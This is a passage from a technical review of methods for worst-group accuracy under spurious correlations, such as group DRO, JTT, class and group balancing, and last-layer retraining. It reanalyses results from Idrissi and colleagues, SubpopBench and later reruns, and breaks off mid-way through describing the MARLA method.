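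They then picked the combination and the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. Choosing by average validation accuracy instead lowered every method's score by at least ten points.

JTT has six settings to tune and the balancing baselines have four, so trying 50 combinations for each method searches JTT's options less thoroughly. The settings listed for group DRO leave out the group-size adjustment that had helped it on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Both choices may somewhat disadvantage the more complicated methods.

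### The results

These are test worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations over the five runs:

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| RWY | no | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
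| SUBY | no | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| RWG | yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| SUBG | yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

RWY gained 6.2 points over ERM on CivilComments, 3.2 on CelebA, and well under a point on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. This is roughly the order we would expect from the change in group proportions.

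The gap between ERM and group DRO is 7.0 points on average. JTT closes about 9% of it, RWY 39% and SUBG 76%. Much of the gap comes from MultiNLI, and leaving that dataset out changes the picture:

| Method | Average of four | Share of the gap closed | Average without MultiNLI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 0% | 75.5 | 0% |
| JTT | 74.1 | 9% | 76.3 | 14% |
| RWY | 76.2 | 39% | 78.8 | 57% |
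| SUBY | 69.6 | −56% | 71.2 | −75% |
| RWG | 78.4 | 70% | 81.3 | 100% |
| SUBG | 78.8 | 76% | 82.2 | 115% |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 100% | 81.3 | 100% |

Without MultiNLI, RWG ties with group DRO and SUBG outperforms it. Among methods that train only on class labels, RWY recovers a little over half the gap and JTT much less.

JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO in Liu and colleagues' experiments but 9% in Idrissi and colleagues', more because ERM scored higher than because JTT scored lower. JTT's score fell from 86.7% to 85.6% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 75.6% on CelebA, while ERM's rose from 72.6% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 79.7% on CelebA. Heavier regularization seems to explain a good part of ERM's improvement. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only runs with a small weight decay and no early stopping, ERM's average over the four datasets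 fell by 9.4 points. With worst-group model selection over a wide range of settings, ERM trails group DRO by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds, less than half of group DRO's standard deviation, so the share of that gap a method closes means little.

On MultiNLI, SUBY trained on 99.9% of the pairs that ERM trained on, yet scored 2.7 points lower. Differences of that size on one dataset can evidently come from which 50 hyperparameter combinations the search drew and from variation between runs. Idrissi and colleagues ran one significance test among the methods that use group labels in training and another among those that don't. The first found a difference only on MultiNLI, caused by group DRO, and the second only on CivilComments, caused by SUBY. With five runs per method, finding no difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

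### MultiNLI and CivilComments

Group DRO beat the next best method on MultiNLI by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the spurious correlation in this dataset is too mild for balancing. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a network has to learn much more about the sentences to classify the other 93%. Balancing removes the correlation completely but makes less use of the data, since SUBG discards 96% of the pairs and the best RWG run stopped after two epochs. Group DRO adjusts its weights during training, so it can apply a milder correction and still learn from all the data.

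Their only direct illustration, which they describe as cherry-picked, is a pair of sentences about coffee cups. The narrator remembers who brought the coffee in one sentence and forgets in the other. The group DRO model responded to the word "remembering", and the balanced models did not detect the contradiction.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance between groups while keeping the amount of data fixed, and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. This later result better supports the idea that full balance is too strong a correction there. Lost data can't be the whole explanation, because SUBG discards 97% of CelebA and still comes within 1.3 points of group DRO. Perhaps hair colour takes fewer examples to learn than whether one sentence follows from another.

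The failure of SUBY is harder to explain. It scored below ERM on Waterbirds and 10 points below it on CivilComments, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against using it. They suggest that random subsampling may pick few or no examples from the worst group. This could explain the Waterbirds result, where SUBY cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56, though the chance of losing them all is negligible. It doesn't explain the CivilComments result, because SUBY keeps every toxic comment there, including the smallest of the four groups, and about 11,600 of the non-toxic comments that mention an identity. The class proportions aren't the cause either, since RWY uses the same ones and beat ERM. The small amount of data can't be the cause by itself, because SUBG trains on even fewer comments and scored 71.8%. Bad luck in choosing settings is also an unlikely cause, as the five best SUBY settings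 all scored between 49.2% and 51.2%.

### Why subsampling and reweighting come apart

SUBG and RWG aim at the same group proportions and reach similar scores, but they behave very differently during training. The reason is clearest in a linear classifier with two classes, $y=\pm1$. Call $m_i(\theta)=y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$ the margin of example $i$, which is positive when the classifier is right. For large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m_i(\theta)}$. Now split the parameters into a length $R$ and a direction $u$, so that $\theta=Ru$, and give each example a weight $w_i$:

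$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{-R\,m_i(u)}=\sum_i \exp\!\Big(-R\Big[m_i(u)-\frac{\ln w_i}{R}\Big]\Big).$$

A weight therefore in effect moves the example closer to the boundary by $(\ln w_i)/R$. If some direction classifies every training example correctly, increasing $R$ always lowers the loss, so without regularization $R$ grows forever. A weight of 50 amounts to a shift of 0.39 when $R=10$, but only 0.004 when $R=1000$. In the limit the weights make no difference, and the classifier becomes the maximum-margin one, whose position depends only on the examples nearest the boundary (the support vectors). Weights don't change which examples those are, but subsampling deletes some of them, so it leads to a different classifier even without regularization.

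Reweighting thus needs something to keep $R$ small, such as weight decay or early stopping. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has one spurious feature, one feature that determines the class, and 1,200 noise features. ERM uses the spurious feature to classify the majority examples and memorizes the minority examples from their noise features. SUBG and RWG both learn the feature that determines the class, but RWG loses worst-group accuracy again if training continues.

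The proof covers only linear models, but the deep networks behaved similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, RWG's average fell by 12 points, group DRO's by 10.3 and SUBG's by 1.5. That would leave SUBG about seven points ahead of group DRO. SUBY fell by 8.5, so the stability comes specifically from subsampling to balance the groups. The best settings from the search are consistent with this. On Waterbirds, the best RWG run used the heaviest weight decay available and stopped at epoch 3 of 360, whereas the best SUBG run continued to about epoch 175.

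Those long runs matter for the claim that SUBG is much faster than group DRO. A SUBG epoch took 5 minutes and a group DRO epoch 39, but a SUBG epoch covers a much smaller set of images. On CelebA the best SUBG run processed about 45,000 images and the best group DRO run 2.5 million. On Waterbirds the counts were about 39,000 and 29,000, so SUBG had no advantage there.

Other theoretical work reaches the same conclusion about the limit. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites a proof that weighting common losses leaves the final model unchanged on separable data, though it can speed up convergence. *Contextures* (2025) extends the result to weights that change during training, as in group DRO, and concludes that such methods cannot improve on ERM because they produce models too similar to ERM's. This matches Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA runs without heavy regularization, where group DRO did no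 better than ERM, but it does not apply to regularized networks, where group DRO led ERM by seven points on average. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase of training, when the weights still have an effect.

Practical training may also stay far from the maximum-margin limit. Hill and colleagues trained the last layer of a network on fixed features, where the linear theory applies directly, and the layer had still not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also poorly predicted its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. So the theory explains why reweighting loses its effect in long training, but it doesn't predict how well a given network will do when training stops at the usual point.

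Idrissi and colleagues point out that early stopping makes reweighting resemble subsampling. RWG draws with replacement, so a short run sees all the minority examples many times and only some of the majority. After $k$ draws from a majority of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples seen is

$$N\Big(1-\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^{k}\Big).$$

They say that the best RWG run on CelebA stopped after 3 epochs and so saw only 44% of the majority examples. But the 138,503 non-blond pictures get half of the 162,770 draws in an epoch, so the formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three. Their table of best settings puts the stopping point at epoch 6.2, which would make it 97%. RWG therefore resembles subsampling only weakly on CelebA. The resemblance is a little stronger on Waterbirds, where the network sees about 64% of the landbirds on land in three epochs, but SUBG keeps only 1.6%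 of them.

### How discarding data can help

According to statistical learning theory, more data usually cannot hurt, so SUBG's success needs an explanation. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the balancing study, looks for one in the maximum-margin classifier.

Suppose two classes have normal distributions over one feature, with equal variance and means $-\mu$ and $+\mu$. The best boundary is at zero. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the rightmost example of the left class and the leftmost example of the right class. Larger samples tend to have more extreme values. The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.85 on average, and the largest of 100 is about 2.51. If the left class has 10,000 examples and the right class has 100, the boundary is on average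 $(3.85-2.51)/2=0.67$ standard deviations too close to the small class, so more of that class is misclassified. Cutting the large class to 100 examples moves the boundary back to zero on average.

This does not happen with a uniform distribution, because the extremes of both samples lie close to the ends of the range whatever the sample size. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling has no reliable advantage in that case and can do slightly worse.

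When classes are balanced but groups are not, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Suppose the attribute moves a group's centre by $\lVert\psi\rVert$ in one of two opposite directions, so that the two groups of a class lie $2\lVert\psi\rVert$ apart. If the cloud of majority examples extends more than $2\lVert\psi\rVert$ further from its centre than the minority cloud does, it covers the minority cloud completely. No minority example is then near the boundary, and the classifier depends only on the majority groups, in which the attribute predicts the class. Subsampling shrinks the majority clouds so that minority examples can affect the boundary again.

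The abstract attributes all this to "heavy tails", which is imprecise. The paper classifies the Gaussian as light-tailed, and its theorems compare distributions like the Gaussian with bounded ones. They don't cover heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto. The theory also assumes separable classes, which for a Gaussian means that the centres must move apart as the dataset grows.

In an experiment on real images, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced the last-layer features of a ResNet-50 to four dimensions and refitted the classifier on a group-balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. They also plotted the main features, which did not look uniform. They claim only that the mechanism "might contribute" to the success of subsampling. That caution seems right, because almost any explanation would predict a gain from balancing.

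Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, asked whether any method could do better than subsampling. They considered two classes of unequal size in training and equal size at test time, with a single feature whose distribution varies smoothly. For every learning method there is some problem of this kind on which the error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

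$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller class. The size of the larger class doesn't appear. An unlimited supply of landbird photographs tells a method exactly how common each feature value is among landbirds, but the method still cannot tell whether a given value is more common among waterbirds. A simple histogram classifier trained on the subsample achieves the same rate, so in the worst case the discarded data were worth nothing beyond a constant factor.

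The result concerns the rate and gives little information about actual accuracies. For $n_{\min}=56$ the bound is 0.04 percentage points, far too small to matter. The result also has exceptions, which Chatterji and colleagues describe for groups. Majority data help if the majority and minority groups overlap a lot, and a method can also do better by using known structure in the shift. Such overlap may explain group DRO's lead on MultiNLI, since sentence pairs with and without a negation word are probably alike in most other respects.

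### Later reruns of the balancing baselines

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) repeated the class-balancing part of the comparison without the 50-way search. It used standard settings and trained every network to completion, which on CelebA took about three times the usual number of steps. The image networks were the newer ConvNeXt-V2, and the text network was again BERT.

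Under these conditions, RWY's worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. Increasing the loss weight of the rare class, instead of sampling it more often, led to the same collapse. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits the smallest group in the rare class, whose members it sees repeatedly. Early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, but choosing when to stop normally requires group labels. There were signs of this fragility in the earlier results of Idrissi and colleagues, whose five best RWY settings for CivilComments ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% in test worst-group accuracy.

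SUBY, which Idrissi and colleagues had advised against, improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and lowered it on Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the difference to which class contains the small groups. On CelebA the only very small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so SUBY keeps them all and their share rises. On Waterbirds the landbirds on water belong to the larger class, and SUBY cuts them by a factor of 3.3. The explanation is convincing for these two datasets, but it predicts no harm on CivilComments, where over a third of the non-toxic comments mention an identity, so it does not account for the 51.2% from the earlier study.

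They also tried a compromise that first cuts the larger class to two or three times the size of the smaller one, then samples the two classes with equal probability. It reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, beating SUBY and RWY on both. On CelebA, plain SUBY was best at 74.1%. The carefully tuned RWY of Idrissi and colleagues scored 86.1% on Waterbirds, 67.5% on CivilComments and 82.9% on CelebA. The networks differ, so the numbers can't be used to rank the methods, but gaps of five to ten points in both directions suggest how much results depend on the details of training.

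Experiments by Hill and colleagues (2025) suggest that group proportions matter more than the method used to change them. They trained networks with ERM and then refitted the last layer on held-out data, varying the ratio of minority to majority examples in each stage from 0.05 to 1. The refitted layer beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. When the ratio was the same in both stages, the two had very similar worst-group accuracies. Refitting on class-balanced data could also repair a network harmed by a poor choice of class balancing. On CelebA, it brought such a network back to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM. This suggests that the collapse of RWY damages the final classifier more than the learned features.

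Neither rerun made group DRO part of its main comparison, so group DRO's lead on MultiNLI has not had the same scrutiny. Tables in newer papers don't help much, because they often mix results from different studies. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists RWG with the same accuracies and error ranges as Idrissi and colleagues, but lists JTT and group DRO with the higher figures that Liu and colleagues reported. RWG is one point ahead of JTT on average in that table, but it was 4.3 points ahead when the two had the same tuning budget.

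### Whether the benchmarks express a real problem

Idrissi and colleagues end by asking whether these benchmarks reflect a real problem and, if so, whether there is room to do better on them than simple balancing. They were suspicious because SUBG did so well with so little data. They thought that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data SUBG throws away.

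In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) required that a benchmark make ERM fail on some groups, give different methods different scores, and agree with similar benchmarks. They judged similarity by $K$, the logarithm of how many times better a group-reweighted network predicts the worst group's test labels than an ERM network does. A high $K$ means that the task is hard because of the spurious correlation.

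By this measure $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI. MultiNLI also fails the third requirement, because its agreement with other benchmarks is almost unrelated to how close their $K$ is to its own. Bell and colleagues therefore conclude that MultiNLI, the one dataset on which group DRO clearly beat balancing, is not a valid test of robustness to spurious correlations. They say they are criticizing how people have used MultiNLI, not the dataset itself.

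Bell and colleagues' recommendation changed when they dropped the invalid benchmarks. Group DRO had the best average over all the benchmarks, but ReSample, a plain balancing method, had the best average over the valid ones. ReSample beat group DRO on six of nine test datasets, though three of those wins were by less than a point. This supports Idrissi and colleagues, but the verdict on MultiNLI is less certain than it appears. $K$ depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues say that values from BERT and from an image network are not comparable. Yet their test compares each dataset with all the others, and only two of the datasets, including MultiNLI, are text.

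Bell and colleagues' last experiment, on Dollar Street, bears more directly on whether the problem is real. The dataset contains photographs of household objects from around the world, and image classifiers are known to do worse on those from homes outside the West. It has a low $K$, so spurious correlation is probably not the main reason for those errors. The three methods they tried on it, including ReSample and group DRO, scored within 0.6 points of each other, all below 60%.

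## Twelve datasets with and without group labels

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on four datasets. In 2023 Yang and colleagues ran 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, both with and without group labels, training more than 10,000 models. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, measures how much accuracy each method loses without the labels. Its averages need some correction before use, because a few columns don't contain worst-group accuracies and the runs with labels used the test set to choose models.

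### The datasets, the algorithms and the search

Five of the datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, MultiNLI and MetaShift. The other seven are:

- ImageNetBG has photographs in nine classes, and its test images show the objects on backgrounds that did not come with them in training.
- Living17 has 17 classes of living things. The subclasses in the test set differ from those in training.
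- NICO++ has 60 classes in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Some of the 360 combinations have no training images.
- MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert hold chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston and at Stanford. The task is to tell whether the patient has any illness, and the attribute is a combination of race and gender.
- CXRMultisite mixes those two archives so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford.
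- MIMICNotes holds notes from the first 48 hours of hospital stays. The task is to predict whether the patient dies, and the attribute is gender.

The algorithms include ERM, group DRO, JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO, along with a family of methods for rare classes. Two of that family, ReSample and ReWeight, are the plain balancing methods RWY and RWG under other names, except that ReWeight changes each example's weight in the loss instead of how often the network trains on it. Mixup trains on blends of two examples, and LISA uses attribute labels to decide which examples to blend. IRM, CORAL and MMD aim to learn features that behave alike in every group. EIIL and GEORGE are not among the 20 algorithms, so SubpopBench gives no evidence about methods that divide the training data into inferred groups.

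For each algorithm and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, then reran the chosen one with three random seeds. For image networks, they varied the learning rate, batch size and method-specific settings, but not weight decay. Idrissi and colleagues had tried 50 combinations with five runs each. The omission of weight decay probably explains much of the difference between the two studies on Waterbirds, where ERM scored 85.5% for Idrissi and colleagues and 69.1% in SubpopBench. It also weakens the oracle, group DRO with full labels, which reached 78.6% on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, compared with 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' runs and 90.5% in Sagawa and colleagues' best run.

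### Classes in place of groups

Without attribute labels, group DRO works on the loss of each class $y$, which is an average over the attributes $a$:

$$L_y(\theta)=\sum_a \frac{n_{y,a}}{n_y}\,L_{y,a}(\theta).$$

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of landbirds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds appear on water. A network that misclassifies every bird on a mismatched background is still right on 95% of each class, so both class losses stay low. Group DRO over classes can therefore correct for a shortage of waterbirds, but it does almost nothing to correct the network's reliance on backgrounds.

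Without group labels, ReSample and ReWeight also balance classes instead of groups. The classes in ImageNetBG and Living17 are already equal in size, so ReWeight has exactly the same scores as ERM there. LISA without attributes has the same scores as Mixup on all 12 datasets, which suggests that they become the same method. IRM, CORAL and MMD can't run without group labels in the training data, which leaves 17 algorithms.

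### Refitting only the last layer

Three methods in SubpopBench are forms of last-layer retraining. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the one that Izmailov and colleagues used. It keeps the features $z(x)$ of an ERM network and fits a new last layer $W$ on a balanced set $B$ drawn from the validation data:

$$\min_W\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell\big(Wz(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(W),$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty on large weights. The method assumes that an ordinary network already has features for both the bird and the background, and that only its last layer relies too much on the background. In a set where each background is equally common in both classes, the background no longer predicts the class, so the new layer gains nothing by using it. With group labels, $B$ has equal numbers from every group. Without them, it has equal numbers from every class.

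Classifier retraining (CRT) also keeps the features fixed and refits the last layer, using class-balanced samples of the training data. It is a better test of class balancing alone, because each class keeps its original mixture of attributes. ReWeightCRT is a variant that reweights the examples instead of resampling them.

### Averages over 12 datasets and over eight

Without group labels, ERM averages 59.9% over the 12 datasets. LfF averages 52.9%, CVaR DRO 57.8% and JTT 60.1%, so none of these methods, which focus on high-loss examples, does noticeably better than ERM. Class resampling averages 64.3%, group DRO over classes 64.5%, CRT 66.1% and DFR 66.2%.

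These averages mix different quantities. On MIMICNotes, ERM has 80.4% in the summary of runs without labels and 83.1% in the summary of runs with labels, but its worst-group accuracy in the detailed results with labels is 18.7%. Group DRO has 72.6% in those detailed results and 83.7% in the corresponding summary, so its lead over ERM is 54 points in the former and 0.6 in the latter. On CXRMultisite, ERM has 50.1% in both summaries and 0.0% in the detailed results. For all but one method, the MIMICNotes summary figure is one to four points below the method's AUROC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), so these figures may be AUROCs for the worse-off group.

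The Living17 and ImageNetBG columns also don't help to measure the value of labels. Neither dataset has attribute annotations, so the runs "with labels" had no more information in training than those without. In addition, the Living17 figures are average accuracies.

Leaving out MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite lowers ERM's average without labels from 59.9% to 58.8% and JTT's from 60.1% to 57.9%, which puts JTT slightly below ERM. The next table also omits Living17 and ImageNetBG, leaving eight datasets.

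| Method | All 12, no labels | All 12, labels | Eight datasets, no labels | Eight datasets, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 62.7 |
| LfF | 52.9 | 55.0 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| CVaR DRO | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| JTT | 60.1 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 66.0 |
| LISA | 60.0 | 69.5 | 60.1 | 74.4 |
| ReWeight | 63.6 | 70.8 | 64.2 | 74.1 |
| ReSample | 64.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.5 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 73.3 |
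| CRT | 66.1 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| DFR | 66.2 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 71.2 |

On the eight datasets, group DRO with labels is about 13 points ahead of ERM without them. Among the methods without labels, DFR closes 68% of that gap, CRT 53%, class resampling 40% and group DRO over classes 39%. JTT and LfF do worse than ERM, with shares of −9% and −77%. JTT closed 75% of the corresponding gap in its developers' experiments and 9% in those of Idrissi and colleagues.

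Methods that use group labels directly lose the most without them. LISA drops 14 points and ReWeight drops 10. With the labels, plain group balancing does as well as group DRO on average, which agrees with Idrissi and colleagues.

### How much the test set helped

For the runs with group labels, Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best each algorithm could do. For the runs without labels, they chose models by worst-class accuracy on validation data. The difference between the two columns therefore includes both the value of the labels and the advantage of selecting models on the test set.

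ERM gives a rough measure of the second part, because it ignores group labels in training. On the eight datasets, it scores 2.2 points higher in the runs with labels, and the whole gain comes from model selection. The gain is zero on Waterbirds, 5.0 points on CelebA and 8.5 on CheXpert. On ImageNetBG, where there are no labels to use, ERM gains 4.2 points. With model selection on the test set for both methods, the gap between ERM and group DRO is 10.6 points instead of 13.

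JTT doesn't use group labels in training either, but it gains 6.7 points, three times as much as ERM. On CelebA it goes from 48.3% to 70.0%, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points over the three seeds. A method whose results vary this much between settings and seeds has more to gain from a perfect choice of model. When the models for both are chosen on the test set, JTT closes 31% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. That is JTT's best case in this benchmark, and nobody could obtain it in practice.

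Test-set selection should make the results with labels an upper limit, but some are lower than the results without labels. With labels, DFR falls from 38.0% to 23.7% on NICO++ and from 75.8% to 71.7% on CheXpert. NICO++ is a noisy test of worst-group accuracy. Several methods score exactly 40.0%, 33.3% or 25.0% on it with no variation between seeds, which suggests that some of its 360 groups have only a few test images.

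### Five datasets one by one

In each cell below, the worst-group accuracy without labels comes first and the one with labels second.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 69.1 | 57.6 / 62.6 | 63.2 / 63.7 | 66.4 / 66.8 | 82.1 / 82.6 |
| LfF | 75.0 / 75.2 | 53.0 / 53.0 | 42.2 / 51.0 | 57.3 / 63.6 | 72.3 / 73.1 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5 / 75.5 | 60.2 / 64.1 | 62.9 / 68.7 | 48.2 / 63.0 | 83.5 / 84.6 |
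| JTT | 71.2 / 72.0 | 48.3 / 70.0 | 51.0 / 64.3 | 65.1 / 69.1 | 82.6 / 83.6 |
| ReWeight | 71.9 / 86.9 | 69.6 / 89.7 | 59.3 / 72.5 | 64.2 / 68.8 | 83.1 / 85.6 |
| ReSample | 70.0 / 77.7 | 74.1 / 87.4 | 61.0 / 73.3 | 66.8 / 72.3 | 81.0 / 85.6 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 / 78.6 | 68.3 / 89.0 | 61.5 / 70.6 | 64.1 / 76.0 | 83.1 / 85.6 |
| CRT | 76.3 / 79.7 | 69.6 / 87.2 | 67.8 / 71.1 | 65.4 / 70.7 | 83.1 / 84.1 |
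| DFR | 89.0 / 91.0 | 73.7 / 90.4 | 64.4 / 69.6 | 63.8 / 68.5 | 81.4 / 85.4 |

Group labels help most on CelebA, where five quite different methods reach 87% to 90% with labels and 68% to 74% without. Class balancing raises the share of blond men only slightly, so it can't replace balancing the groups.

On MultiNLI, class methods can't do much because the classes are nearly equal in size, and none of the 17 algorithms beats ERM by more than half a point. With group labels, group DRO leads LISA by 2.7 points, ReSample by 3.7 and ReWeight by 7.2. Idrissi and colleagues had found a lead of 8.4 points over the next best method, so two independent comparisons have put group DRO ahead on this dataset.

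The CivilComments results are more confusing. Idrissi and colleagues gained 6.2 points over ERM by sampling the classes equally, but in SubpopBench the same method is 2.2 points below ERM, so class balance alone doesn't explain the results. Square-root reweighting, a milder correction, scored 68.6%, the best result without group labels, and CRT scored 67.8%. The methods that did well either weighted the rare class less than equal sampling does or did not change the features. This fits LaBonte and colleagues' later finding that equal class sampling collapses on this dataset when training runs long.

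On MetaShift all the differences are small, since ERM already reaches 82% on the worst group. On CheXpert (not in the table), ERM scores 41.7% without group labels, but DFR, ReSample and group DRO over classes all score between 74% and 76%, as high as any method scores with group labels. About nine in ten of its X-rays belong to one class, so class labels are enough. Results by type of shift follow a similar pattern.

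Higher worst-group accuracy also came with lower scores on other metrics. In the CelebA runs with labels, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.4%. The lower of the two classes' precisions fell from 76.4% to 61.5%, so presumably almost four in ten people the network classified as blond were not blond. Liu and colleagues likewise reported that JTT's average accuracy fell short of the best on each dataset by a mean of 4.2 points across their four datasets.

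### DFR on Waterbirds

DFR scores 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels, which looks like the strongest label-free result in SubpopBench. That is 12.7 points above CRT, the next method in the table, and only 2.0 points below DFR with group labels. On CelebA, DFR scores 16.7 points lower without group labels than with them.

The likely reason is the data on which DFR refits its last layer. Each class in the Waterbirds validation set is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so drawing equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds balances all four groups. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, and DFR scores about the same as class resampling on that dataset.

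A side experiment supports this explanation. Yang and colleagues ran DFR on Waterbirds with 11 networks that differed in architecture and pretraining. Averaged over the 11 networks, worst-group accuracy was 85.3% with group labels and 85.4% without.

This also affects the overall ranking. DFR leads CRT by 0.1 points over all 12 datasets, but without Waterbirds, CRT leads by about one point, 65.1% to 64.2%. A user with an ordinary, skewed validation set should expect DFR results closer to those on CelebA.

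### Labels in the validation set only

In the middle regime, a method trains without group labels but uses them to choose its settings. On Waterbirds, using the labels this way makes almost no difference in SubpopBench. Group DRO over classes scores 73.1% with or without validation labels, CVaR DRO scores 75.5% either way, and JTT and LfF change by at most 0.3 points. The balanced validation set explains this too. Across all datasets, Yang and colleagues report an average loss of less than two points when models are chosen without group labels, by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

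*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for more datasets in this regime. Validation labels raise CRT's worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points on CelebA and 0.7 on CivilComments, make no difference on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and lower it by 0.6 on CheXpert. With labels in training as well, CRT reached 87.2% on CelebA in SubpopBench, compared with 70.4% in this paper. For class-balanced retraining, nearly all the benefit of the labels comes from training on them.

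Other methods improve much more with a labelled validation set. In the results that Gourabathina and colleagues collect from earlier papers, GIC reaches 89.4% on CelebA and CnC reaches 88.8%, both within two points of DFR with full labels. GIC trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute and forms groups from its predictions, while CnC uses contrastive learning. JTT reaches 81.1% as tuned by Liu and colleagues, against 48.3% in SubpopBench without any group labels. These scores come from different teams with different tuning, so the exact differences mean little, but those factors alone probably don't explain JTT's 33-point gap.

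Validation labels can also limit how much a method lowers worst-group accuracy. On GRACE, a registry of hospital patients with acute coronary syndrome, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. Without group labels, JTT scored 67.2% and AFR, which refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, scored 52.7%. With validation labels they scored 90.2% and 87.6%, still below ERM.

### Pretraining on more images

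The images used to pretrain a network can matter more than group labels. Yang and colleagues compared versions of the vision transformer ViT-B pretrained on three datasets of increasing size. They trained each version on Waterbirds with ERM and no group labels.

| Pretraining data | Images | ERM, Waterbirds | DFR, Waterbirds | ERM, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 49.4 | 81.2 | 40.4 |
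| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9 | 88.9 | 47.5 |
| SWAG (Instagram photographs) | 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 88.6 | 52.5 |

Changing only the pretraining data improves ERM by 33 points on Waterbirds and shrinks DFR's advantage over it from 32 points to 6. On chest X-rays, ERM gains 12 points and remains far below the roughly 71% that DFR reaches with the same networks. Better pretraining thus seems to help much more with bird photographs than with an imbalance between sick and healthy patients. It also makes a new method's results harder to compare with older ones, unless both start from the same network.

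### Low-rank adaptation

The main method in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation*, by Gourabathina and colleagues, is misclassification aware rank-limited adaptation (MARLA), which refits less than the whole last layer. The idea is that an ERM network's errors on neglected groups lie along a few directions in its feature space, so correcting along those directions should be enough. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists MARLA as a baseline under the name LEIA.

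MARLA trains an ordinary network on 80% of the training set and keeps the other 20% as an adaptation set. For each example in the adaptation set, let $p_i$ be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The example's weight is

$$\mu_i=\frac{e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma(1-p_j)}}.$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour examples that the network gets wrong. With $\gamma=5$, an example with $p_i=0.1$ counts about 55 times as much as one with $p_i=0.9$. The ratio between two weights can't exceed $e^\gamma$, which limits the influence of a few extreme examples.

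MARLA then computes the covariance of the features under these weights,

$$\Sigma=\sum_i\mu_i\,(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top,\qquad \bar z=\sum_i\mu_i z_i,$$
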